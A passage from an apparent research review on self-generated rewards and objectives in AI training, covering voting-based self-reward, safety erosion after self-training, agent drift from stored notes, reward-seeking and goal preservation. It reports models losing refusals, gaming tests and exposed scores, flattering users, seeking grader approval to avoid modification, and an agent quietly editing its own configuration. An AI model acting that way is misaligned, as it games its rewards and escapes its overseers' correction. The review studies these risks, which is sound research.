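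These differences are small. A model could also exploit the reward by picking an answer in its first step and never reconsidering, which would earn a perfect consistency score whether or not the answer was right. The exploration bonus discourages this, but training lasted only one pass through the data, so it was a limited test of whether a model would find the shortcut.

### Models that never gained

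Most of these successes came from Qwen models. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen models with Meta's Llama models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. They trained the models on 1,024 problems, using either majority voting or self-certainty, a measure of the model's confidence, as the reward.

Using self-certainty as the reward led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only the Qwen models specialised in mathematics. A general-purpose Qwen model improved for a while on science, then collapsed after 500 updates as its outputs converged on a single response. The other models never improved.

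Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to what the models had learned beforehand. The Llama models often reached correct answers in mathematics through steps that did not support them, which suggests that the models were memorising answers. To test this, the team first trained a basic Llama model on about 43,500 problems with full worked reasoning that led to correct answers. Majority voting then produced real gains. Training on only the final solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Adding 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked reasoning made the gains larger.

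A model may be able to supply its own reward only after it has learned to reason well from other sources. Rahman and colleagues cite experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones, so a higher score after majority voting doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the votes about which answers were right.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that considering one problem at a time is misleading. Each update adds together what the model learns from a whole batch of problems, all of which change the same parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem contributed less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage unless many wrong labels push the parameters in the same direction.

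Suppose that each of B problems pushes the parameters with a force of 1, and that ρ is the average alignment between two pushes, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The length of the combined push is

√(B × [1 + (B − 1)ρ])

Wilson and colleagues measured an alignment of about 0.022 among the updates from correct labels. If each update has size 1, 256 correct labels would give a combined push of about 41. If 64 of the labels were wrong and their errors were unrelated, the errors would add up to a push of only 8. If all 64 errors pointed the same way, they would add up to 64 and outweigh the correct signal. In the experiment, errors from majority voting had an alignment of about 0.0004 or less, no more than random rewards produced.

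They also compared the average update direction under various rewards with the direction under verified answers. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite, although sampling error can take an estimate slightly above 1. The results below are for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Responses scored wrongly | Direction compared with verified reward |
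|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Verified, with about 20% of scores reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Verified, with about 20% reversed according to length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Verified, with about 30% reversed according to length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Score from a separate reward model | No right-or-wrong score | 0.982 |
| Confidence | No right-or-wrong score | 0.902 |
| Length of the response | No right-or-wrong score | −0.415 |

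The two rows with 20.4% are the most informative. Random errors did no damage to the direction, but the same number of errors ruined it when they all followed one rule. Confidence falls short for a similar reason, since it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

This also explains how a model can learn to solve problems on which its majority answer was wrong. In the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. Wilson and colleagues calculated that, for 82% of them, the update from the whole batch would still make a correct answer more likely. They also tracked 66 difficult test problems, outside the training set, on which the model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 updates, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Neither result could occur if each problem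 had its own separate scores, as in Zhang and colleagues' proof.

The errors cancel only if they differ from problem to problem and the batches are large and varied. The votes also have to come from the current model. Labels from the original model were nearly as accurate but delivered much less of the correct update. Wilson and colleagues expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when the model sees the same problems so often that the errors build up.

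Even under good conditions, rewards based on verified answers worked better than rewards based on voting. Before training, the model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of a set of MATH problems. After 20 updates, it was right on 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with verified answers.

### Do the findings conflict?

The two results mostly don't conflict, because they describe different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues' run made 20 updates of 256 problems each, or 5,120 problems in all. Shafayat and colleagues' model had gone through between 6,400 and 9,600 problems before its accuracy on DAPO peaked. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ, but Wilson and colleagues' run probably ended before a collapse would have appeared.

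The errors also stop cancelling during the collapse. A habit of answering 1 is the same mistake on every problem, so once a model starts to acquire it, larger batches can't average it out. In Wilson and colleagues' own run, the errors from different updates had an alignment of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward, and they accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. It is unknown whether this small shared part would have grown into a collapse.

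The Llama results are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues found that, before training began, majority voting and verified answers gave almost exactly the same average update direction for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Rahman and colleagues trained the same model with majority voting, and it did not improve. Starting with an update in the right direction is evidently not enough to improve the model. The errors may have become aligned soon after training began, but neither team measured this.

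The two accounts of the collapse also lead to different advice. Shafayat and colleagues got good results from fixed labels, and suspected that a constant supply of new problems drives a model towards a single answer. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh votes and fresh problems. Their advice has better evidence for short runs, because they measured its effect on the updates directly. Fixed labels seem safer for long runs, because they remove the reward for agreeing on nonsense.

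### Models that prefer their own work

Voting on mathematics problems at least deals with answers that are right or wrong. Self-grading is meant for work such as reports and research, where quality is a matter of judgement and the model may be biased towards its own output. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work.

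A model that grades itself this way during training would give its highest rewards to work that resembles what it already produces, so training would make such work more common. In Wilson and colleagues' terms, this is the worst kind of error because it skews rewards in the same direction on every task. Meta-Rewarding might not correct it, since the model could apply the same preference when comparing its own judgments.

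How much damage this would do is uncertain. The separate reward model in the table also had preferences that applied to every problem, and they turned the update only slightly away from the correct direction. But a slight bias in a constant direction adds up over thousands of updates, whereas random errors largely cancel.

### From wrong answers to wrong values

None of these experiments trained a model on questions of value, so anything they imply about values is an inference from how the rewards work. Suppose a user shows an assistant a poor business plan and asks whether it is good. The assistant flatters the user 40% of the time, is frank 35% of the time and avoids the question 25% of the time. Because a majority-vote reward does not depend on which response is correct, the arithmetic is the same as for the mathematics problem, and after ten updates the assistant would flatter the user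 91% of the time.

Errors may not cancel out for values as they do for mathematics. A model that makes an algebra slip on one problem will probably make an unrelated slip on the next. But a tendency to flatter, like the rule about length, can affect thousands of conversations in the same way, so large and varied batches would strengthen it. This is the main reason to expect self-supplied rewards to be more dangerous for values than for mathematics, though someone would have to measure whether such errors push in the same direction to confirm it.

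There is also less reason to trust a majority vote on questions about values than on mathematics problems. Correct solutions to a mathematics problem agree because it has one correct answer, whereas responses about values may agree because one opinion appeared more often than another in the model's training text. A split of 40, 35 and 25 percent may be appropriate when thoughtful people disagree about the question, and rewarding the majority answer would turn that reasonable uncertainty into near-unanimity. The votes are also harder to count, because a person or model has to decide which free-form responses express the same view.

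Developers could still see some warning signs without an answer key, such as a sudden rise in agreement or KL divergence, so they could stop a run that was collapsing as abruptly as the one on DAPO. They would be less likely to notice a gradual shift toward flattery, because flattering responses read well, unlike those of a model that answers 1 to everything. To find the best point to stop, developers would need people to judge a sample of responses, and those people might also favor the flattering ones.

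The other fixes also work differently for values than for mathematics. Training on the cases where a model already agrees with itself would make its strongest opinions stronger, including the bad ones. Fixed labels from an earlier model look more promising for values. Developers want the new model to become better at mathematics than the earlier one, but they may want its values to stay close to those of a model they have tested and found acceptable. The labels would still preserve the earlier model's faults, and they would cover only the situations the developers had thought to include.

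## Do a model's earlier values survive training on objectives it generates?

Training on labels from an approved earlier model at least favors preserving that model's values. Most systems that generate their own objectives have nothing similar. Absolute Zero rewards a model for setting and solving coding problems, and the rewards are the same whether or not the model would still refuse to help a user write a virus. Developers who test such a model for safety and then keep training it need to know how long the test result will remain valid.

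### How a safety certificate can lapse

Sheth and colleagues give a formula for the case in which a system passes inspection and later exceeds the allowed misalignment. An open-ended system produces a series of outputs, and A_t′ is its output at time t′. M_t stands for what an inspector has learned from all the outputs up to time t. L(M_t, A_t′) is the alignment loss, which is higher the worse the inspector's model rates that output against human values. The inspector certifies the output if its expected loss is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails if

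there are times t < t′ < t* such that E[L(M_t, A_t′)] ≤ ε and E[L(M_t, A_t*)] > ε.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and a household robot's expected loss over the next four months is 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.07. A certificate for the first three months would be correct, but an owner would be wrong to rely on it in the fourth, when the loss exceeds ε. M_t is the same in both halves of the condition, so the failure doesn't depend on the inspector changing their mind about what counts as aligned.

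The condition describes a possible outcome but doesn't show that it tends to happen. A robot with losses of 0.04, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01 also meets the condition, even though it is mostly improving. Sheth and colleagues point out that the condition doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, so a system could keep surprising people with well-aligned outputs forever. The formula also doesn't account for where the objective came from, so a model that trains on rewards written by people can meet the condition too. Only experiments can show whether self-generated objectives make values drift.

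### Three systems that trained themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety of models before and after self-training. It used the published versions of Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent, three systems that generate their own practice tasks. AgentGen writes simulated environments, then planning tasks within them, and trains an agent on attempts at those tasks. SEAgent learns to operate a computer, and its curriculum generator sets harder tasks as it improves.

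| System | Starting model | Safety test | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, in general and coding versions | 400 harmful requests from HarmBench and about 21,000 from SALAD-Bench | Fewer safe responses from every model |
| Absolute Zero, coding versions only | As above | 160 requests for malicious code | Fewer refusals |
| AgentGen | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 2,000 risky situations in simulated environments | Fewer safe attempts |
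| SEAgent | UI-TARS-7B-DPO | 140 computer tasks with harmful instructions or hazards such as phishing sites | More unsafe intentions in most risk categories |

Before self-training, SEAgent explicitly refused harmful or biased instructions and avoided clicking on phishing websites. Afterwards, it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the websites.

To see how the decline developed, Shao and colleagues ran Absolute Zero's training themselves on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps, repeating the HarmBench test every ten steps. The share of safe responses trended downwards, and they concluded that each round of self-improvement removes a little more of the model's original safety. But they fitted smoothed curves to the results, and smoothing can make a few abrupt drops look like a steady decline, so the curves are better evidence that safety declined than that every step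 contributed.

One of the Absolute Zero models then received a short course of safety training. Its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training. Developers therefore can't assume that a quick repair will work, but the damage may not be permanent, since a longer course might have done more.

In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues report that a model trained from Llama wrote, while inventing a puzzle, that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". They called this an "uh-oh moment". The alarming boast fits the proposer's role, because the proposer gets more reward when the solver usually fails. Testing whether the model's values had changed would require counting such passages before and after training.

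### What caused the decline?

The Absolute Zero results are hard to interpret because some of the models started as base models. A base model has learned to continue text, with little or no training in how to behave as an assistant or when to refuse. If a user asks it how to build a bomb, it may ramble, and a classifier for harmful content may count the rambling as safe. Self-training could then lower the safety score just by making the model better at answering questions, without removing any value it had.

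This objection applies less to the malicious-code test, which counted only clear refusals as safe, so useless code did not improve a model's score. Refusals still fell after training. AgentGen and SEAgent are also better evidence of a real loss, because AgentGen's starting model had already been trained as an assistant and SEAgent's had openly refused harmful instructions.

Even if the loss of safety is real, it may have little to do with who wrote the tasks. Qi, Zeng and colleagues had shown by 2024 that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless data can make it more willing to obey harmful requests. Shao and colleagues cite that work and suspect that safety training is often shallow enough for further training to erode. They also found that safety fell even when the self-generated data contained nothing openly harmful. If 200 steps of training on any coding problems would have had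 the same effect, it doesn't matter that the model wrote these ones.

Comparing a model with its earlier self can't separate these explanations. To isolate the cause, an experiment would train two copies of one safety-trained model with the same algorithm and the same number of updates. One would practise on problems it invented, and the other on problems people wrote, matched for subject and difficulty. A third copy could practise on problems from a separate, frozen model, to test whether it matters that the proposer changes along with the solver. If the first copy lost more refusals than the other two, self-generation would be the cause. None of the before-and-after results above comes from an experiment with these controls.

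Some evidence suggests that objectives set by people can do similar damage. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four test environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as appearing safe only in situations that looked like tests, or altering a score field the environment had left exposed. Some shortcuts spread through further training or became harder to remove. In some cases, the model's ordinary performance score stayed level or improved while the shortcut became more common.

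### How training changes a trait it never mentions

A reward can change a trait without referring to it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation is

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / (average of w)

Here z measures the trait, w is how strongly selection favours each response, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to do better. Suppose half of a model's answers to coding problems begin by considering possible harms. Those answers solve the problem 50% of the time, while the others solve it 60% of the time because they leave more room for code. If training favours answers in proportion to their success, with no direct penalty for considering harms, the covariance is −0.025 and the average of w is 0.55.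 The share of answers that consider harms therefore falls by about 4.5 percentage points in the first round, to 45.5%. After ten rounds it is about 14%.

*Trait Hitchhiking* tested the idea on a toy policy with a fixed list of actions. The reward depended on an action's hidden quality, and the experimenters made a separate trait correlate with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative. If none of the actions displayed the trait, it couldn't change.

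Shao and colleagues' models lost refusals after practising on harmless code, even though the previous result, taken literally, suggests they would keep them because they never had an occasion to refuse. The likely reason is that a language model uses the same parameters for coding problems and harmful requests, so an update that makes it more likely to complete the first can also make it more likely to complete the second. The toy policy has no such link because it stores each action separately.

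This is a reason to worry about self-generated tasks even if each one is no worse than a human-written task. The model's choice of tasks determines which traits accompany success, and a person may never look at the mixture. Shao and colleagues note that developers can add safety examples to a dataset they curate, but have fewer opportunities to do so when a system produces its own data. Such a system can also train for much longer than the supply of human-written problems would allow.

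### When the model also sets the score

In the experiments so far, something outside the model's control usually decided whether an attempt had succeeded. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) also removed this outside check. Zhong trained a small, 2-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,400 prompts about AI risk, its own nature and moral dilemmas. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, without any criteria. Training then reinforced the answers that the model had rated above the average of the 16.

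Zhong repeated this 60 times. Half of the runs told the model that it was in training and could use this to shape itself, and half only asked it to grade its answer. Within each version, every run started from the same parameters and used the same prompts in the same order, so the runs differed only by chance. Yet one run produced a model that claimed human feelings, another produced a Party loyalist, and a third produced a model that wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense. In another run, the model learned to announce that its answer deserved full marks. The original model had always identified itself correctly and denied having feelings.

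Small random differences could probably grow during this training. If the model happened to rate a slightly mystical answer above the rest, the update would make mystical answers more common and could also make the model more inclined to rate them highly, and nothing in the reward would correct this. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret. Runs with a fixed reward would also differ somewhat, so we would need to compare against them to tell how much of the variety came from self-scoring. Still, the project is direct evidence that a model's existing character doesn't necessarily keep it from changing when it sets its own reward, at least for a small model on prompts with no right answer.

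### Changes in memory and in programs

An agent's behaviour can also drift without any training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through software problems for three rounds and write notes on its strategies. With those notes in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat the notes only as a reference raised its refusal rate to 66.9%.

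This kind of drift can be sudden. A simulated customer-service agent behaved well for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, because it had inferred from its records that refunds earn good ratings. Sheth and colleagues mention a real agent, built on the OpenClaw software, that reportedly scheduled a nightly job to add instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

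No one altered a training objective or a model's parameters in these cases, so they aren't evidence about self-generated objectives. The changes are also easier to reverse than those made by training, since an owner can delete a file of notes but can't delete one lesson from a network's weights.

A system can keep using a version that has been found to fail. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied how failures persist by having fixed language models repeatedly edit small programs, in most cases to make them cheaper to run. One program originally checks the user's permission before acting on each request. An edited version stores the result and checks again only when the user's access token changes. This version is cheaper to run and passes every test. The service then starts to allow delegated permission, which someone else can withdraw without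 changing the token. The edited program keeps acting for users who have lost their permission.

After a change like this, 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe, while the original programs all remained correct. Programs edited by Qwen3 Coder also stayed correct, and those edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block work they should have allowed. The initial tests had been accurate for the old conditions.

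The rule for choosing between versions affected whether unsafe programs stayed in use. In 48 further runs, Zhang and colleagues used existing software for evolving programs, which keeps an archive of earlier versions and their scores. With the old scores, the software kept choosing an unsafe program in 22 runs, although each run's archive contained a correct one. When they retested the archived programs and updated the scores, the software chose a correct program in all 48 runs. The programs chosen with updated scores still behaved unsafely under new combinations of events in 3 of the 48 runs, compared with 25 when the software used the old scores.

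Another common rule keeps the current program if every proposed replacement fails its tests. In every case where the current program was unsafe and all the proposals failed, this rule left it running, but going back to the original program restored safety. Starting repairs from the original program instead of the broken one also helped, though how much depended on the language model. The main study tried testing every candidate in full and, separately, going back to an earlier program that still passed. With either remedy, the final programs were fully correct and cost on average over 43% less to run, excluding the cost of the tests.

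An outer loop that trains models must also choose which version to keep and which to train next. If it keeps the checkpoint with the best old safety score, it can repeat the mistake made with the archive. Zhang and colleagues could record every unauthorised action exactly, and the original program was still correct under the new conditions. A developer who returns to an earlier model, by contrast, loses whatever the model has learned since and has much weaker tests of whether its values are sound.

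### Which goals do changing objectives favour?

Training can weaken a model's old habits and also strengthen reward-seeking, the disposition to work out what the current grader rewards and do that. If the tasks and scores keep changing, a habit suited to one of them soon stops earning reward, but a reward-seeking model can succeed under all of them.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Such cases suggest reward-seeking, but a model can seek reward without writing that it does, and it may not believe what it reads in a prompt. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it on invented articles and textbooks.

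They made two copies of a model. One copy learned that graders reward a certain style of code, f, while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure, called the grader gap, is

(how often the first copy uses f) − (how often the second copy uses f)

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap, and one that followed neither would have a gap near zero. Because the two authorities always disagree, the method can rule out frequent mention in the articles as the only reason the model adopts a style.

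Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during the run, while gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The later version's honesty also depended more on what it thought the grader rewarded. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. The set of articles the model had learned from strongly affected whether the later version kept its promise, but had little effect on the earlier version.

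The measure also behaved as expected on models whose dispositions the researchers knew. When Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tasks, the model's average grader gap on one feature rose from 33 points to 86. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the main finding in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. That was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run produces reward-seekers.

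The o3 result also doesn't involve self-generated objectives, but a prediction about training variety links it to them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first.

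A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each rewarded update doubles a strategy's weight, and reward-seeking starts with a millionth of the weight of each habit that works in only one environment. After 40 updates in a single environment, reward-seeking and the habit have both doubled 40 times, so reward-seeking still has a millionth of the habit's weight. If the 40 updates are split evenly between two environments, each habit doubles 20 times while reward-seeking doubles 40 times. The 20 extra doublings multiply reward-seeking's relative weight by about a million, which makes it about equal to each habit's. With four environments, reward-seeking ends up with about a thousand times the weight of each habit.

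Systems that invent their own tasks aim for a wide variety of them. Reward-seeking can work across all these tasks, but a model that tries to do what its user intends can also carry that disposition from one task to the next. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios chosen to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of tests, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine which general disposition a model will acquire.

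Whether a model's earlier values survive may depend on how accurate the scores are. A model that seeks reward earns more than one that follows people's intentions only when the scores don't match what people want. Suppose the model that follows intentions earns the reward on 98 tasks in 100, and the reward-seeker earns it on all 100. If training increases each disposition in proportion to its reward, the odds of reward-seeking grow by about 2% a round, or roughly 24,000-fold after 500 rounds. On this reasoning, Absolute Zero should be fairly safe, since Python's answers are rarely wrong, and a system that keeps writing new and imperfect reward formulas should be at greater risk. Running Højmark and colleagues' test on successive versions of both kinds of system would test this reasoning.

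### Would an agent protect its own values?

Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that capable agents would try to keep their goals from changing. He imagined an agent that loves books and someone who wants to make it enjoy burning them. The agent can foresee that its altered self would destroy books, and it judges that future by its current goals, so it has a reason to prevent the alteration.

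Let U be the agent's present measure of how good an outcome is, and V the measure that it would have after a change. Let a_U be the best plan according to U, and a_V the best plan according to V. Then

U(a_U) ≥ U(a_V)

because no plan can score higher on U than the plan that is best by U. An agent that compares the two futures using U will therefore never prefer the change for its own sake. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that gains in its dealings with others by visibly adopting a new goal. The inequality also assumes that the agent will be equally capable in both futures. If the training that changes its goals also makes it much more capable, it might accept some drift.

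The argument applies to a model in training only if the model has goals about the future, understands that training may change them, and can do something about it. Shao and colleagues' models lost their refusals without apparent resistance. We would expect this if refusing was a habit the models had picked up rather than a goal they planned around, so the experiments provide little evidence about more capable agents.

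Self-generated objectives could make good values more stable than ordinary training does, because a system that generates its own objective already has a way to influence how training changes it. A robot that cares about vases could put vases in the rooms where it practises, so that careful movement keeps earning reward. A model that writes rubrics could include a criterion for honesty. Even in Absolute Zero, where a formula scores the proposals, many problems would earn the proposer about the same reward, so it could choose between them on other grounds without losing much reward.

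The same methods would protect bad values just as well. An assistant that had come to value flattery could write rubrics that reward a warm tone and never propose a task where frankness would score higher. A robot that had learned to put things into white containers could put white bins in every practice house and keep scoring perfectly. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may also seek its grader's approval to avoid being modified. Its behaviour in training would then look right, and further training would have little to correct.

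Developers therefore have reason to want stable values only once they have good grounds for thinking the values are right. Until then, they need to be able to change the model's values through further training, which also leaves its good values open to drift.

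## Can a learned objective be audited?

Developers can't decide whether a model's values are worth keeping until they know what its training has been rewarding. They can start from the intended meaning if people wrote the reward, but if a system wrote it, someone has to investigate. An auditor might investigate different things: what the objective rewards, how the outer loop chose it, or what behaviour an agent learns from it. For example, a robot's owner could read every line of a reward function that a model wrote and still not know why the penalty for breakages is so small, or whether the robot will break anything.

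### Reading code

The easiest objectives to audit are written in words or code, like DR Tulu's grading criteria or Eureka's reward functions. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) includes the code of seven loss functions written by GPT-4, which gives a good idea of how much reading can achieve. The losses were for training language models on human preferences, where a person has chosen between two responses to a prompt. The researchers tried about 100 losses, each time training a 7-billion-parameter model with the one GPT-4 proposed, then giving GPT-4 the model's score so it could propose another.

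The loss that won the search is called Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss. Its code calculates a value labeled in a comment as an adaptive quantile, but never uses it. A programmer can discover this in a minute, but someone who relied on the name would describe a mechanism that does nothing. The loss is in effect a blend of two standard losses. The weight on one of them starts at a half and passes 99% once the variance of the model's preferences across a batch exceeds about 4.6. The blend might therefore amount to a single standard loss for most of a training run, but checking this would require measuring the variance during training.

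Reading the losses also revealed a mistake in five of the seven. Each loss has a setting, β, that controls how far training may move the model from its starting point. A loss should multiply its input by β before doing anything else, but these five used the raw input in an intermediate step. The mistake never affected the scores because every run in the search set β to 0.05, but anyone who later chose a different β would have unintentionally changed the shape of the loss. Lu and colleagues corrected the five by hand.

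### A formula with a wrong-way slope

One of those five, which they named DiscoPOP, is short enough to write as a formula. Let ρ measure how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than it did before training. With x = βρ, the loss is

(1 − s) × log(1 + e^(−x)) + s × e^(−x), where s = 1/(1 + e^(−x/0.05))

The logarithm is the loss used by DPO, a standard method that people designed, and s shifts the weight from it to the exponential as ρ grows. With β at 0.05, the two losses have these values:

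| ρ | DPO's loss | DiscoPOP's loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| −2.4 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 1.4 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 10 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

Training moves a model towards lower loss. DPO's loss falls steadily as ρ rises, so it always pushes the model towards the response that people chose. DiscoPOP's loss rises as ρ goes from −2.4 to 1.4, so in that range it pushes the model towards the response they rejected. Every pair of responses starts in that range, at ρ = 0.

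The odd stretch surprised Lu and colleagues because models trained with DiscoPOP did well. On one benchmark, such a model beat GPT-4 in 13.2% of comparisons, compared with 11.2% for a model trained with DPO. In another test, which trained a smaller model to write positive film reviews, 92% of the training pairs lay above the peak at 1.4. The formula alone doesn't explain how those pairs got past it. Only 1.35% of pairs lay between the trough and the peak, and their two reviews differed much less in tone than usual, so the stretch may filter out doubtful comparisons.

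With β at 0.01, however, the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews. Lu and colleagues suspect it had settled on the wrong side of the peak. An auditor could have predicted this kind of failure from the formula, but it took training runs to find out which settings cause it.

### A rule made of weights

Nobody can read DiscoRL's rule in this way, because it is a neural network. Oh and colleagues identified some of what the agents' unlabelled predictions had come to track, such as large rewards some way ahead and how undecided the agent would later be between actions. But these findings describe the agents' predictions, not the rule that trains them. According to Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, the analysis also covered only Disco57. Luo calls the update machinery of the stronger rule, Disco103, an "uninspected black box".

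An auditor can still experiment on the weights. The learned rule Disco103 has a memory that carries over from one update to the next, and Luo tested its effect by resetting it to zero after every update. Luo used the rule to train agents on Catch, a small game with a paddle and a falling ball, and multiplied all the rewards by a constant. The rule trained good agents at every scale from a thousandth of the normal reward to a thousand times it, but without the memory it did so only at the normal scale and above. The memory evidently helps the rule cope with small rewards in Catch, but in a version of Breakout, erasing it made no difference to the range of scales that worked.

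Such experiments can easily mislead. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch halfway through training, agents using Disco103 recovered much better than agents using DQN, which looked like a strength of the learned rule. But DQN had been storing about three and a half times as much old experience, most of it misleading after the switch. When Luo gave both methods equal storage, DQN did slightly better.

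An experiment also tests only what someone thinks to test. A person reading DiscoPOP's formula can notice the wrong-way slope without looking for it, whereas Luo had to suspect that the scale of rewards mattered before testing it.

Developers could also replace the network with a readable formula. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, fed artificial inputs to learned rules, recorded the outputs, and had a program search for a formula that reproduced them. If developers then train agents with the formula instead of the network, an auditor can read the actual objective rather than an approximation. But Goldie and colleagues found that formulas do not scale well to rules with a memory or many inputs. They cite one network that researchers rewrote as a formula by hand, but all its inputs came from two quantities. DiscoRL's rule has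 a memory and takes in hundreds of numbers, so requiring a readable rule might sacrifice much of its performance.

### Useful but unreadable

People can also see all of the training material and not understand it. Clune describes a generative teaching network whose student learned to recognise digits faster from generated images than from real ones. An auditor could print out every generated image and not see a digit in any of them. The outer loop judged the images only by how well the student did afterwards, so they did not need to look like digits. Nothing pushes a search for useful training material towards readable material unless the meta-objective also rewards readability.

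In this case it hardly mattered, because people could test the student on real digits whose correct labels they knew. If the student were learning to give medical advice, testing it would be much harder, and its developers would have more need to understand its training data. Even readable training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned, as Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026).

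### Tracing how the outer loop chose

An auditor who understands an objective may still need to know where it came from. Suppose a robot's reward has lost its penalty for breakages. If the outer loop removed the penalty because the evaluation doesn't measure breakages, it will probably remove it again if someone restores it. If the penalty disappeared by chance, restoring it may be enough.

Sheth and colleagues warn of cascading differences, which make causes like these hard to identify. Investigators usually test for a cause by changing one thing, rerunning the process and comparing the results, but two runs of an open-ended process soon differ in so many ways that investigators can't tell which differences the change caused. They may also be unable to recreate the feedback the system received or its internal state at the time.

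Careful engineering removes part of the difficulty of auditing a learned objective. Because DiscoRL's discovery process is deterministic and saves checkpoints, Oh and colleagues could restart it from a checkpoint and get exactly the same continuation. An exact rerun shows what happened but not why, so to find a cause, an auditor could adapt Ecoffet and colleagues' idea of continuing copies of a search with different random numbers.

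Suppose the robot's penalty disappeared in round 300, and the auditor restarts training twenty times from round 290. If the penalty disappears in nineteen of the twenty runs, something already in place by round 290 is responsible. The auditor could then add breakages to the evaluation and repeat the restarts to see whether the penalty survives. If it disappears in only one run, the original loss was probably bad luck. The runs can diverge without invalidating the test, because the auditor is only counting how often the penalty disappears.

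Sheth and colleagues' argument is strong for a single unusual event but weaker for a tendency, because an auditor can measure a tendency by running the process repeatedly. But repetition can take a great deal of compute. Twenty complete runs of the process that discovered Disco103 would occupy the same chips for 50 days, although restarting from a late checkpoint would take less time.

Exact reruns are also harder to achieve when a language model is part of the outer loop. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) reports tests on school mathematics problems in which models always picked their most likely next word. One model still switched between right and wrong answers on 8% of the questions across identical reruns. If a search depended on fifty such answers, each with an independent 8% chance of changing, a rerun would match the original less than 2% of the time. Developers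 can avoid this by saving every response and replaying it. But the saved responses can't show what would have happened under a different evaluation, because the model would soon face prompts it never answered in the original run.

Outsiders can read DiscoPOP but may be unable to repeat the search that found it, which is the opposite of the problem with DiscoRL. The search relied on GPT-4, a closed model, and Lu and colleagues concede that this limits reproducibility.

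Even without a rerun, an auditor can use good records to judge how much to trust a choice. In Lu and colleagues' search, GPT-4 both wrote the losses and graded the answers to the 80 questions used to score them. The winning loss scored 7.978 out of 10, and DPO scored 7.888. On a benchmark not used in the search, a model trained with the winning loss beat its starting model in 72% of comparisons, compared with 79% for DPO. With about a hundred candidates and such a small margin, luck probably helped decide which loss scored highest.

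### Searching a model for a hidden objective

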